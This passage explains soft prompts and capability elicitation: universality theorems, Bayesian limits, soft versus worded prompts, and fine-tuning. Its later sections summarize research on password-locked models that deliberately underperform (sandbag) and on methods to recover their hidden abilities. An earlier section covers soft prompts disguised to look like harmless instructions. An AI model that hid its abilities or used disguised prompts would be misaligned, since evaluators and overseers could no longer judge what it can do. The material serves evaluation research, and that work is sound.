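In later work, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Approximating functions that turn one sequence into another takes a number of layers proportional to the sequence length. They also bound the prefix length needed for a given precision. These results are consistent with their earlier ones because they only require that suitable weights exist, and with those weights the attention does not need to change.

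Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, prove universality for transformers with one layer and one head. But they also show that, to guarantee such a model can memorize any dataset, the number of soft-prompt vectors must grow exponentially with the model's width times the length of the input. For a five-token review and a width of 4,096, that product is 20,480.

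*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer approximate a broad class of smooth functions, even when the layer's weights are random. The proof uses kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts the output for a new input by averaging known outputs, giving more weight to those with similar inputs. Attention also takes a weighted average, so a soft prompt can make the layer carry out the same calculation. Hsu and Lai find the prompt by solving linear equations, without gradient descent. In their construction, the input determines how attention is divided among the prompt's vectors, whereas in the trained GPT-2 prefix this division depended little on the input.

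| Theorem | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Designed for a given L and ε | No practical limit on length |
| Petrov and colleagues (2024) | Some suitable set exists | Longer for higher precision |
| Hu and colleagues | Designed for prompt tuning | Exponentially many vectors in the worst case |
| Hsu and Lai | Random | Length trades off against the size of the vectors and the model's width |

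Similarly, according to *Ask, and it shall be given*, a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt.

### Why a prompt that exists may be impossible to find

An evaluator works with a model whose weights came from pretraining on text and were not designed to read tables out of a soft prompt. Some weights make universality impossible. Petrov and colleagues give the example of a feed-forward network that multiplies everything by zero, after which no prefix can restore the lost information. Pretraining is unlikely to produce weights that extreme, but nobody has shown that it produces weights that allow universality.

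The prompt may also need more numerical precision than computers normally use. When Petrov and colleagues extend their lookup table to inputs of two words, each entry in the vector has to store a table of replies. With a vocabulary of ten words, each entry needs ten billion possible values. A 16-bit number, the usual format for running large models, has at most 65,536. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so each entry would need vastly more values.

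Even if a good prompt exists at a reasonable length and precision, gradient descent may get stuck in a local minimum before finding it. The 32-layer model that failed to sort may be a small example, since results with other prefix lengths show that it could be made to sort.

Lastly, the prompts in several of these proofs contain the answers. A researcher who can write down the correct reply to every input can store those replies in the prompt, but the resulting score then measures the prompt rather than the model. Hsu and Lai's theorem is an especially clear example because their model has learned nothing. If prompts were truly universal, they could make a model do anything, but a successful prompt would then reveal very little about what the model had learned.

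### Prompts as evidence

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that pretraining text comes from many kinds of sources, such as recipes, court judgments and chess games. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer which kind it is reading. The ideal method is Bayesian. It keeps a probability for each possible source, updates those probabilities after each token, and averages the sources' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. With enough capacity and training, a network should come close to this ideal.

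On this account, a prompt is extra evidence about the source. It can raise the probability of a task only if the model already assigns that task a nonzero probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor, and zero times anything is zero.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Suppose a model has seen many sequences of tosses, each from a different coin, and every chance of heads from 0 to 1 was equally common. Before it sees a new coin, the ideal predictor has a uniform prior. After n tosses with k heads, it predicts heads with probability:

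(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose an evaluator wants the model to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, using a prompt of six tosses. After a prompt with k heads, the model predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/8, so the possible predictions are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and so on up to 0.875. The closest to 0.2 is 0.25, from a prompt with one head.

A longer prompt can make the prediction exactly 0.2, but the prediction also has to stay near 0.2 as more tosses follow. After one head in eight tosses, the predictor gives 2/10, or 0.2. Eight tosses are weak evidence, so if the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 3/11, or about 0.27. After 199 heads in 998 tosses, the prediction is also 0.2, but another head raises it only to about 0.201. With enough tosses, a prompt can bring the ideal predictor arbitrarily close to the right behavior for a single coin.

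Suppose instead that each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance. The best predictor assigns probability only to those two values. After six heads in ten tosses, it assigns about 94% probability to the 0.8 coin and predicts heads with probability 0.76. The predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of only 7/12, or about 0.58, because it still assigns substantial probability to nearly fair coins.

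No prompt made of tosses can turn one predictor into the other. After k heads in n tosses, the belief in each possible chance of heads, p, is proportional to:

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This curve has one peak, at k/n. A prompt with three heads and three tails puts the peak at 0.5, which is wrong for both coins. More tosses make the peak narrower but never split it into two peaks at 0.2 and 0.8.

### The coin experiment

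The argument so far applies to prompts made of real tosses. The vectors in a soft prompt don't correspond to any toss, so in principle they could put the network into a state that no sequence of tosses would produce. To test this, Genewein and colleagues pretrained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM on tosses from random coins, then adapted both networks to the single coin and to the two-coin mixture.

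They compared nine tuning methods. Four of them trained a prefix of six positions at the input:

- The best sequence of real tosses, which they found by trying all 64.
- Blends of heads and tails, such as 30% heads and 70% tails.
- Any pair of numbers in place of the two that normally encode heads or tails.
- A soft prompt, with 128 freely chosen numbers in each vector.

The other five methods tuned weights in the embedding layer, the output layer, both of these, the whole network, or small LoRA matrices in the transformer's attention layer. The researchers repeated each tuning run ten times with different seeds, using sequences of 50 coin tosses. They tested the results on 2,048 new sequences of 200 tosses and measured how much worse each network predicted than someone who knew the coin's bias.

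For the single coin, the soft prompt was the only kind of prefix that reached the theoretical optimum in both networks. Its six trained vectors therefore did better than any six tosses could. The prompt kept working past the 50 tosses used in training, with only a slight decline by 200.

None of the four kinds of prefix reached the optimum for the two-coin mixture, though the soft prompt improved on the untuned network. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks, and LoRA did so in the transformer. A soft prompt of 25 vectors also fell short of the optimum, so the six-vector prompt did not fail simply because it was too short.

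The soft prompt thus avoided the limits on six real tosses but was still subject to the limit on mixtures. The Bayesian argument does not cover soft prompts, so it did not guarantee that the mixture limit would hold. Genewein and colleagues treat this result as evidence that the theory is still a useful guide.

The coin results may not carry over to language models. The coin model learned only to estimate one number, whereas a language model has probably seen many texts in which the reader must work out which of two cases applies, so it may handle some mixtures that the coin model could not. Genewein and colleagues also note that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a large model, because nobody fully knows its pretraining distribution. The results may also overstate what soft prompts can do, because the experiment used vectors of 128 numbers for a vocabulary of two tokens, while a large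 model's vocabulary normally has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers.

### Prompting an untrained network

Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for networks with random weights. The prompts barely improved the LSTM, but they brought the transformer close to the optimum for both the two-coin mixture and coins with random biases, although a gap remained. The other kinds of prefix had little effect on the transformer.

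This is evidence against the view that a soft prompt only brings out what a model learned in pretraining. To predict a random coin well, a network has to keep something like a running count of heads and update its forecast after every toss. The untrained transformer did this with only six trained vectors in front of the input. Random attention layers seem to contain enough useful structure for a prompt to turn them into a simple predictor, which is consistent with Hsu and Lai's theorem.

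However, the soft prompt was trained on sequences of 50 tosses, and the untrained transformer's predictions got rapidly worse beyond that length. In the pretrained transformer, the prompt for the single coin kept working almost four times as long. If a prompted ability disappears as soon as inputs are longer than the training examples, evaluators could treat that as a warning that the prompt may be supplying much of the ability. Predicting coin tosses is also a very easy task, and prefixes seem to do much less for untrained networks on language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a randomly initialized GPT-2 with a trained prefix barely beat always guessing the most common answer.

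## Soft prompts compared with prompts made of words

If a soft prompt gets a model to do something that worded prompts did not, either no text can produce that behavior or the right text exists and nobody has found it. The difference matters to a company whose customers can only type, because they could produce the behavior only in the second case.

### Searching over vectors and over words

Genewein and colleagues could find the best prompt of six coin tosses by trying all 64 possible sequences. Trying every prompt is infeasible with real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of five tokens. An evaluator could instead improve one prompt a token at a time, but testing every replacement at all five positions would still take 250,000 runs of the model for each batch of examples.

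Searching over vectors takes much less computation than searching over words, because gradients can be used to adjust the vectors directly. If the prompt is five vectors of 4,096 numbers, one forward and one backward pass are enough to adjust all 20,480 numbers at once. A token can't be adjusted slightly, only replaced with another token. A program can use the gradient at "movie" to estimate which other word would lower the loss, but that word's embedding is usually too far away for the estimate to be reliable, so the program has to run the model to check each candidate.

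Soft prompts also allow more inputs than text prompts do. Every text prompt is one possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt of a given length does at least as well on the training examples as the best text prompt of that length. In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) give the example of finding the year someone died by putting the person's name before "performed until his death in". This prompt suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. A soft prompt could weaken "performed" and the maleness of "his" while leaving "death" unchanged, or emphasize a word by making its vector longer.

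The drawback is that nobody can type the resulting prompt, because typed text can only produce vectors from the embedding table. The vector for a weakened "his", for example, is not in the table.

### Factual questions to BERT

Qin and Eisner tested the idea on BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Their main dataset covers 41 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, with an average of about 1,700 known pairs for each. They replaced the words of each prompt with trained vectors, left the model frozen, and tested it on pairs held out from training. The table gives the share of blanks that BERT filled correctly with its top answer, when only the vectors at the input layer were trained:

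| Prompt | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, one per relation (LAMA) | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Mined from text or paraphrased (LPAQA) | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Words found by a gradient-guided search (AutoPrompt) | 43.3% | Not reported |
| Soft prompts that started as mined prompts | 48.8% | 51.0% |
| Soft prompts that started as random vectors | 47.3% | 49.4% |

The random vectors scored 0.7% and 2.3% before training, so a good starting wording turned out to matter little. (The paper's headline BERT scores are slightly higher because they mostly match its results for training vectors in every layer.)

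The gap between the handwritten prompts and the soft prompts exaggerates the advantage of vectors over words, since nobody had tuned the handwritten prompts on the training pairs. AutoPrompt is a fairer comparison because it also uses training data to search for prompts. The soft prompts beat it by 5.5 points on BERT-base, but on RoBERTa, a similar model, the scores were almost equal, at 40.6% and 40.0%.

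Qin and Eisner also combined the predictions of about 28 soft prompts for each relation. A single soft prompt, initialized from the handwritten prompt, scored 45.8% on BERT-large, still above the 39.4% from mined prompts.

The gains were much smaller when none of the correct answers in the test had appeared as answers in training. BERT-base went from 18.9% to 23.0% and BERT-large from 23.8% to 27.0%. Qin and Eisner conclude that language models contain more knowledge than earlier tests had shown, though some of the improvement may have come from the training pairs. BERT predates models trained to follow instructions, so its sensitivity to wording is a poor guide to how current models behave.

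### Limits on text prompts

Finding the best text prompt can also be hard in a formal sense. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a fixed transformer and a set of questions with answers, it is NP-complete to decide whether any text prompt within a given length limit brings the loss below a chosen value. This holds even for a single question.

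NP-complete problems are a family of puzzles that no known method solves quickly in every case. One of them, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to find prompts for every transformer would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. But the proof uses specially built transformers, so it doesn't establish that prompts for any particular trained model are hard to find. It also doesn't show that the best soft prompt is easy to find.

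Another of their theorems limits what text prompts can achieve. For some sets of questions and some target loss, no transformer can reach the target for every possible set of answers if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. This is because the model's outputs for two of the questions become too similar as the prompt grows. Hu and colleagues proved that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorize any dataset, but Yu and colleagues note that the two results don't conflict because their settings are too different. An evaluator also needs only the correct set of answers.

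A soft prompt has far more capacity than a prompt of the same length made of words. Specifying ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 156 bits, while specifying ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes 655,360 bits. The extra capacity leaves more room for useful instructions, and also for quirks of the training examples.

Because the number of text prompts is finite, Yu and colleagues can bound the difference between a prompt's success rates on the examples and on new ones. The bound is too loose to be very useful in practice. For a ten-token prompt, it takes about 94,000 examples to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

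Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer gets longer. Such a prompt can still be useful. Suppose a correct 1,000-token proof has to begin with an unusual idea, and a short prompt raises the probability of the first token from 0.001 to 0.9. The whole proof becomes 900 times more likely, but the average loss falls by only about 0.007.

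Prompts much longer than the answer can outweigh the question, so the model gives nearly the same answer to any question of the same length that ends with the same token.

To illustrate these results, Yu and colleagues gave four models 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt:

| Text added to the problem | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
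|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for that problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The request for a proof made no difference to any of the totals, which is surprising because models usually vary a little from run to run. The hints helped, but Yu and colleagues had made them by compressing the answers to about a tenth of their length. The higher scores therefore show that the models can finish a solution once they have its main idea, but not that they could have found the idea themselves. The experiment included no soft prompts and no search for better wording, so it can't measure the gap between soft prompts and prompts made of words.

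### A soft prompt and written instructions

Zhang and colleagues made a direct comparison using a soft prompt of 256 vectors for mathematics. The frozen model, or student, was GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-SFT. The teacher was GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-RL, the same model after reinforcement learning. They measured how closely the student's next-token probabilities matched the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in a response, this is:

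D(T‖A) = Σ T(w) log[T(w)/A(w)]

T(w) and A(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the other model give to token w, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Zhang and colleagues averaged it over all positions and calculated the share of the original gap that a prompt closes:

G = 100 × [1 − D(T‖A)/D(T‖S)]

S is the student without a prompt and A is the student with one. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "But" and "So". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the divergence is 0.51. If a prompt moves the student's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.02, and the prompt has closed 96% of the gap.

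Zhang and colleagues collected two answers from the teacher to each of 100 competition and textbook-style mathematics questions that they had not used for training. They then gave every model the same answers, so differences in what each model would have written did not affect the comparison.

| What Zhang and colleagues added to the student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
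| An instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| A longer instruction that also asks for a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| An instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| A higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The soft prompt seemed to make the student check its work, because it made "But", "Check" and question marks more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely. The checking instructions were written for this reason. The best instruction scored only one point higher than the one that didn't mention checking.

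The soft prompt also influenced the model throughout the answer. It kept 80% of its effect when Zhang and colleagues let only the response tokens attend to it, and 33% when they let only the input tokens attend to it. Most of its effect therefore did not depend on changing how the model processed the question.

The comparison strongly favored the soft prompt, because it had been trained to fit the teacher's answers, while the three instructions were written by hand. Zhang and colleagues did not search for better text, and they analyzed only one soft prompt. They also reported no test scores for the instructions, and a low G does not mean that an instruction failed to improve the model's mathematics, since a model can solve more problems without choosing its words as the teacher would. The result is good evidence that describing a soft prompt's apparent effect may not reproduce that effect,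 but weaker evidence that no text could reproduce it.

### Reading the nearest words

An obvious way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. When Qin and Eisner did this for the relation between musicians and instruments, they got words such as "songs", "saxophonist" and "theater". The words fit the topic but did not form meaningful phrases or show why the prompts worked.

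Nearest words can also be actively misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts that did one task while their nearest words described something else. They used the loss:

task loss + γ × ‖P − E(text)‖²/L

P is the soft prompt, E(text) is the table of embeddings of an unrelated text, and L is the number of tokens. The second term pulls each vector towards a chosen word, and γ sets the strength of the pull. Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts. About half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences.

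A disguised prompt had to be almost as accurate as an ordinary soft prompt of the same length, and its nearest words had to match the chosen text. Khashabi and colleagues measured the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of the chosen text's words that appear among the nearest words with the share of the nearest words that appear in the chosen text. On movie reviews, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the F1 score was 98%. The hardest task was classifying questions by the type of answer they need, where accuracy fell from 88% to 86% and the F1 score was 86%.

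This is possible because each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, and training only has to find a vector in that region that works. A soft prompt could therefore look like a harmless instruction but make the model do something else. The method worked less well for very short texts. With four tokens, prompts that stayed accurate had a match below 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues disguised their prompts on purpose, but ordinary training can also leave the nearest words uninformative. Zhang and colleagues checked soft prompts for six models and found that, in each one, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word, so reading off the nearest words would mostly recover the words that training started from. Yet in five of the models, the vectors had moved far from their starting tokens, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means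 that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). With thousands of dimensions, most unrelated vectors have a similarity close to zero, so 0.3 can still be the best match in the vocabulary.

Soft prompts may also lie far from ordinary text. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites a 2023 workshop paper by Bailey and colleagues, *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, for the finding that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from natural language. If so, even the token nearest to a soft prompt vector may approximate it poorly.

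### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. They first trained a separate soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of several hundred language tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They then used LoRA to train a copy of the model to take a soft prompt as input and write a description of its task. They used 539 tasks for training and 96 others for testing.

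One test compared each translation with the task's original instructions using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The translations averaged 0.238, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT, an earlier method that copies a soft prompt's internal activations into a prompt asking the model to describe the task.

A description can score well on word overlap just by sounding right, so Kongsomjit and colleagues also used the translations as prompts. They generated ten for each task, kept the one that did best on the training examples, and ran it on new examples. The answers had an average ROUGE-L of 0.22 against the correct ones, compared with about 0.7 for the original soft prompts. The translations therefore kept roughly 32% of the soft prompts' performance, while InSPEcT kept 13%.

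The translator may not cause all of the loss. On the training tasks, the original human instructions also scored only about 0.2. The form of the answers could be part of the reason. If the correct answer is "positive" and the model writes "The sentiment is positive", the model is right but gets a ROUGE-L of only 0.4. Training the soft prompt gets the model to answer with just the one word. The gap between 0.22 and 0.7 therefore reflects both lost information about the task and differences in format.

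Some translations were wrong. The soft prompt for grading movie reviews on a five-point scale became an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, calls for retweets, and information. The instruction reads as fluently as the correct translations, so an evaluator would have to test it to notice the mistake.

The translator was also trained only on descriptions of tasks, so its translations can't show how a soft prompt gets the model to do them. Each base model probably needs its own translator. The translations transfer more easily, and they worked at least as well on GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model whose users cannot insert vectors.

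### Training a prompt that the model can describe

Maher (2026), in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, tried to make soft prompts readable by changing how they are trained. The experiments used Gemma 3 4B IT, a small Google model, and soft prompts of four vectors. In one experiment, a soft prompt was trained to reproduce the model's behavior after the instruction "Be concise." When placed at the start of the input, it closed 97% of the KL gap between the model with and without this instruction. But when Maher asked the model what the soft prompt meant, its answers included "Rewrite."

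Maher then trained the vectors inside short phrases such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", switching between phrases during training. These soft prompts closed 99% of the gap, and the model now described them as "Be concise." The same change helped with a soft prompt for replying in Spanish. The model had answered questions about that prompt in Spanish, but now it replied in English that the prompt called for Spanish.

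A soft prompt succeeded if the model described it correctly and it activated the same internal features as the original instruction. Maher found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often correspond to recognizable concepts. "Be concise" activated 532 features in one layer. The ordinary soft prompt activated five of them, and the one trained inside phrases activated 36.

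Both instructions were easy to put into words, so Maher also tried a target with no obvious wording. Maher changed the model's internal activations directly to make it write in a dark, literary style, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The ordinary soft prompt closed 76% of the gap, while the one trained inside phrases closed 66%, so making a soft prompt readable may make it less effective. When asked to describe the prompt trained inside phrases, the model produced "Emulate J.G. Ballard", but also instructions involving names it had apparently invented.

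There was no correct wording to check these descriptions against. A better test would have been to run "Emulate J.G. Ballard" as an ordinary prompt and measure how much of the gap it closed, but Maher does not report doing so. Maher tested the method on only three targets and one small model, so it is promising but unproven for the complicated abilities that evaluators care about.

### What an evaluator can say about text-only users

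Suppose a model scores 80% on a test with a soft prompt and 30% with the best of 200 worded prompts. The evaluator can say that anyone who can insert vectors could reach 80%, which for an open-weight model includes anyone with suitable hardware. Someone who can only type could reach at least 30%, but the evaluator doesn't know whether they could do better, because the 200 prompts are a tiny share of the possible ones.

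The evaluator should therefore report both how the text search worked and the best score it found. Three handwritten instructions, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, are a weak search. An automatic search with the same training examples as the soft prompt is much stronger, and with RoBERTa it removed almost all of the difference. A fair comparison also lets the text prompt include worked examples, since a user could type those too. Users may also add their own knowledge, and the AIME hints show how much a few relevant ideas can help.

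If the evaluator can put the soft prompt into words, the best test is to run those words as a normal prompt on new examples. A score of 80% would show that a user could get the same performance by typing that text. A low score would be inconclusive, because the translation may have lost what made the soft prompt work.

Until someone finds such a text, the evaluator can't claim that users can reach 80% by typing. But a developer deciding on safeguards shouldn't assume that users will stay at 30%, since far more people will try prompts after release than before it. Text prompts could even exceed 80%. The best soft prompt can match any text prompt of the same length, but training may not have found it, and users can write longer prompts.

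## Soft prompts compared with fine-tuning the weights

Anyone who can insert vectors into an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. An evaluator estimating what such a person could achieve therefore needs to know how close a soft prompt comes to fine-tuning. On ordinary tasks, soft prompts have matched fine-tuning in some studies and fallen far short in others. Models with deliberately hidden abilities are a better test of elicitation, but researchers have rarely tried soft prompts on them, though they have often tried fine-tuning.

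### Results from 2021

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, using all five sizes of T5. Prompt tuning did clearly worse on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched even the stronger of two fine-tuned versions, a single model trained on all eight tasks at once. Each prompt had less than 1/20,000 as many trained numbers as the model had weights.

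Longer prompts did not enable smaller models to match full fine-tuning. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* notes that T5 XL, the second-largest model, stopped improving once the prompt reached five vectors, yet prompt tuning only became comparable with full fine-tuning at around 10 billion weights. The largest model did well with a single vector. Lester and Constant suggest that a larger model needs less of a push to perform a task, which is consistent with these results but does little to explain them.

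The comparison may have slightly favored soft prompts. Lester and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates for the prompts but fine-tuned the models with the T5 software's default settings, adjusting only the batch size.

They also expected fine-tuning to be better than soft prompts at overcoming habits from pretraining. For example, soft prompts often failed to correct the original T5's use of special tokens in the mid-sized models. An evaluator could face a similar problem with a model that has learned to hide an ability.

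Soft prompts sometimes transferred better to a related task than fine-tuned models did. Lester et al. trained both to detect duplicate questions, then tested them on detecting paraphrases in news sentences. The soft prompts reached 76.3% accuracy and the fine-tuned models 73.1%. When the training and test tasks were swapped, soft prompts led by only half a point in accuracy, and fine-tuning had the higher F1 score.

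Prefix tuning also did well with much smaller models. Li and Liang used it to describe tables with GPT-2 and summarize text with BART, training only 0.1% as many parameters as the models contain. It performed comparably to fine-tuning when trained on all the data, and better when data was scarce or the topics were missing from the training examples. The prefix's starting values matter a lot when data is scarce, so an evaluator with few examples should train several prefixes before drawing any conclusion.

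### Seven methods on one newer model

Belanec and colleagues ran a broader comparison in PEFT-Bench. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, on 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and code. Full fine-tuning was not among their seven methods, but four of the methods change how the model's layers compute:

| Method | What it trains | Trained numbers | Average score |
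|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Small matrices added to weight matrices | 14.7 million | 80.1 |
| LNTuning | The layers that normalize activity | 266,240 | 77.8 |
| BitFit | Constants added to queries and values | 163,840 | 75.3 |
| IA³ | Scaling factors inside each layer | 196,608 | 74.7 |
| P-tuning | 100 input vectors and their network | 53.1 million | 51.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 input vectors | 409,600 | 50.0 |
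| Prefix tuning | 32 positions in every layer and their network | 34.2 million | 45.9 |

The model averages about 57 before any training, so all three prompt-based methods made it worse on average. (The published averages differ by up to four points from the averages of the individual scores, but all three fall below the original model either way.) The number of trained parameters can't be the reason, since BitFit trains fewer than prompt tuning does.

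Prompt tuning lowered the score on 21 of the 27 datasets. An evaluator can always leave the soft prompt out, so a prompt that does worse than no prompt is a sign that training failed. Belanec and colleagues think prompt-based methods would need settings chosen more carefully for each dataset.

The starting values may be part of the problem. Each soft prompt started as the embeddings of 100 random tokens from the vocabulary. If the benchmark's low learning rate barely changed these vectors, the model's input still had roughly 100 random tokens before each question.

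On the duplicate-questions task, prompt tuning missed input vectors that would have worked much better. It reached an F1 score of 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for the untrained model, while P-tuning, which also puts its trained vectors at the input, reached 78.2%. LoRA reached 88.2%. But P-tuning scored zero on three other datasets, and its results varied widely when Belanec and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds. They attribute most zeros to the model giving the same answer to every question. LoRA was also less stable than usual on two of the smallest datasets, though its average scores there were still good.

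Weight tuning did not always help either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 79.2% before any tuning. All seven methods lowered the score, LoRA to 69.1% and prompt tuning to 73.6%. Training the model to imitate the dataset's solutions probably disrupted its own way of reasoning, which already solved most of the problems. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore understate a model's ability.

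Prompt tuning used more memory and computation than LoRA. The benchmark's cost penalties imply an average peak of about 42 GB of memory for prompt tuning and 28 GB for LoRA. Part of the difference comes from spikes in prompt tuning's memory use, typically during the first 1,000 training steps. Because the inputs were short, the 100 extra vectors also added roughly a third to the computation for each input, while LoRA added almost none.

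PEFT-Bench is good evidence that LoRA is more dependable than soft prompts when the settings aren't tuned. It covers only one model and one learning rate, so it shows little about the best a soft prompt can do. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings to suit soft prompts and got much better results.

### Models with a known hidden ability

An ordinary benchmark has no answer key for elicitation. If LoRA raises a score from 57% to 80%, nobody knows whether a better method would have reached 90%, or how much of the gain came from new learning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose. They made each password-locked model in three steps:

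1. Take a capable model and, for most tasks, fine-tune a copy of it to do the task as well as possible.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate that copy, so that it attempts the task but does it badly.
3. Train the capable model to answer like the strong copy when a password is in the prompt, and like the weak model when it isn't.

For coding, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor programs of a model with 1 billion. The ability is still in the DeepSeek model, because the password brings it back. An evaluator who doesn't use the password can then test a method by how much of the lost performance it recovers:

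R = 100 × (E − L)/(U − L)

L is the score of the locked model, U is its score with the password, and E is its score after elicitation. If a model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it, a method that gets it to 40% has recovered 75% of the gap.

On tasks with long answers, such as programs and mathematical solutions, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred demonstrations. Each answer there is a single letter, which carries much less information than a whole program, and a model can memorize it.

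Fine-tuning on one recognizable kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, and even abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden behind a different password.

Demonstration quality mattered more than quantity. Training the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised them above Llama's level but not to their full ability, however many answers they saw. Models trained on reference explanations of errors in code also stayed well below their full ability at explaining such errors, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance without good demonstrations, provided the model's starting answers weren't too poor.

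Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking to password-locked models. Circuit-breaking is training originally designed to stop harmful output by disrupting the internal activity that leads to it. In a circuit-broken model, leaving out the password changes the model's internal activity as well as its answer. The password still works, so the evaluator can still tell how well the model can do.

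Text prompts recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, failed on both. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods improved the results, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

### Changing a few activations

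Two papers from 2026 claim to match or beat ordinary fine-tuning with much smaller changes. In August, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revisited the poor results of steering. At a given layer, they compare a model's average activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. The difference gives a direction, v, with length one. They then change the activity h to:

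h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

The first subtraction removes h's component along v, and the last term adds t, the average component in honest answers. Ordinary steering shifts every input by the same amount, whereas grafting gives every input the same value along v.

In one small locked model, this value was −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached about 31, then rose sharply. Setting it to zero therefore had little effect, and weak steering might have none, which could explain why earlier steering attempts failed. Le and colleagues tested which layers brought the model's predictions closest to its honest ones, and used at most five.

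| Model | Recovered by grafting | Recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models made by Le and colleagues, multiple choice | 94% to 101% | 90% to 103% |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' locked Mistral-7B-Instruct | 99% | Not reported |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' locked Mistral-7B base model | 94% | Not reported |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' locked Gemma-2-9B | 44% | Not reported |
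| Three locked coding models | 92% to 105% | Not reported |
| Circuit-broken model made by Le and colleagues | −11% | At most 19% |

A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it did with its password. The eleven models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. One was a Gemma-2-9B, like Hofstätter and colleagues' model, and grafting recovered 99% of its hidden performance. The partial result on their version therefore can't be due to the Gemma model alone, and how a model is locked must also matter. An evaluator won't know in advance which kind of lock a real model resembles.

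A more serious limitation is that the honest answers for the eleven locked models came from running them with the password. Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest answers were enough, but a real evaluator may not have even one honest answer. When Le and colleagues worked out the direction on a harmless task, without the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning doesn't need honest answers from the model, because the demonstrations can come from other sources.

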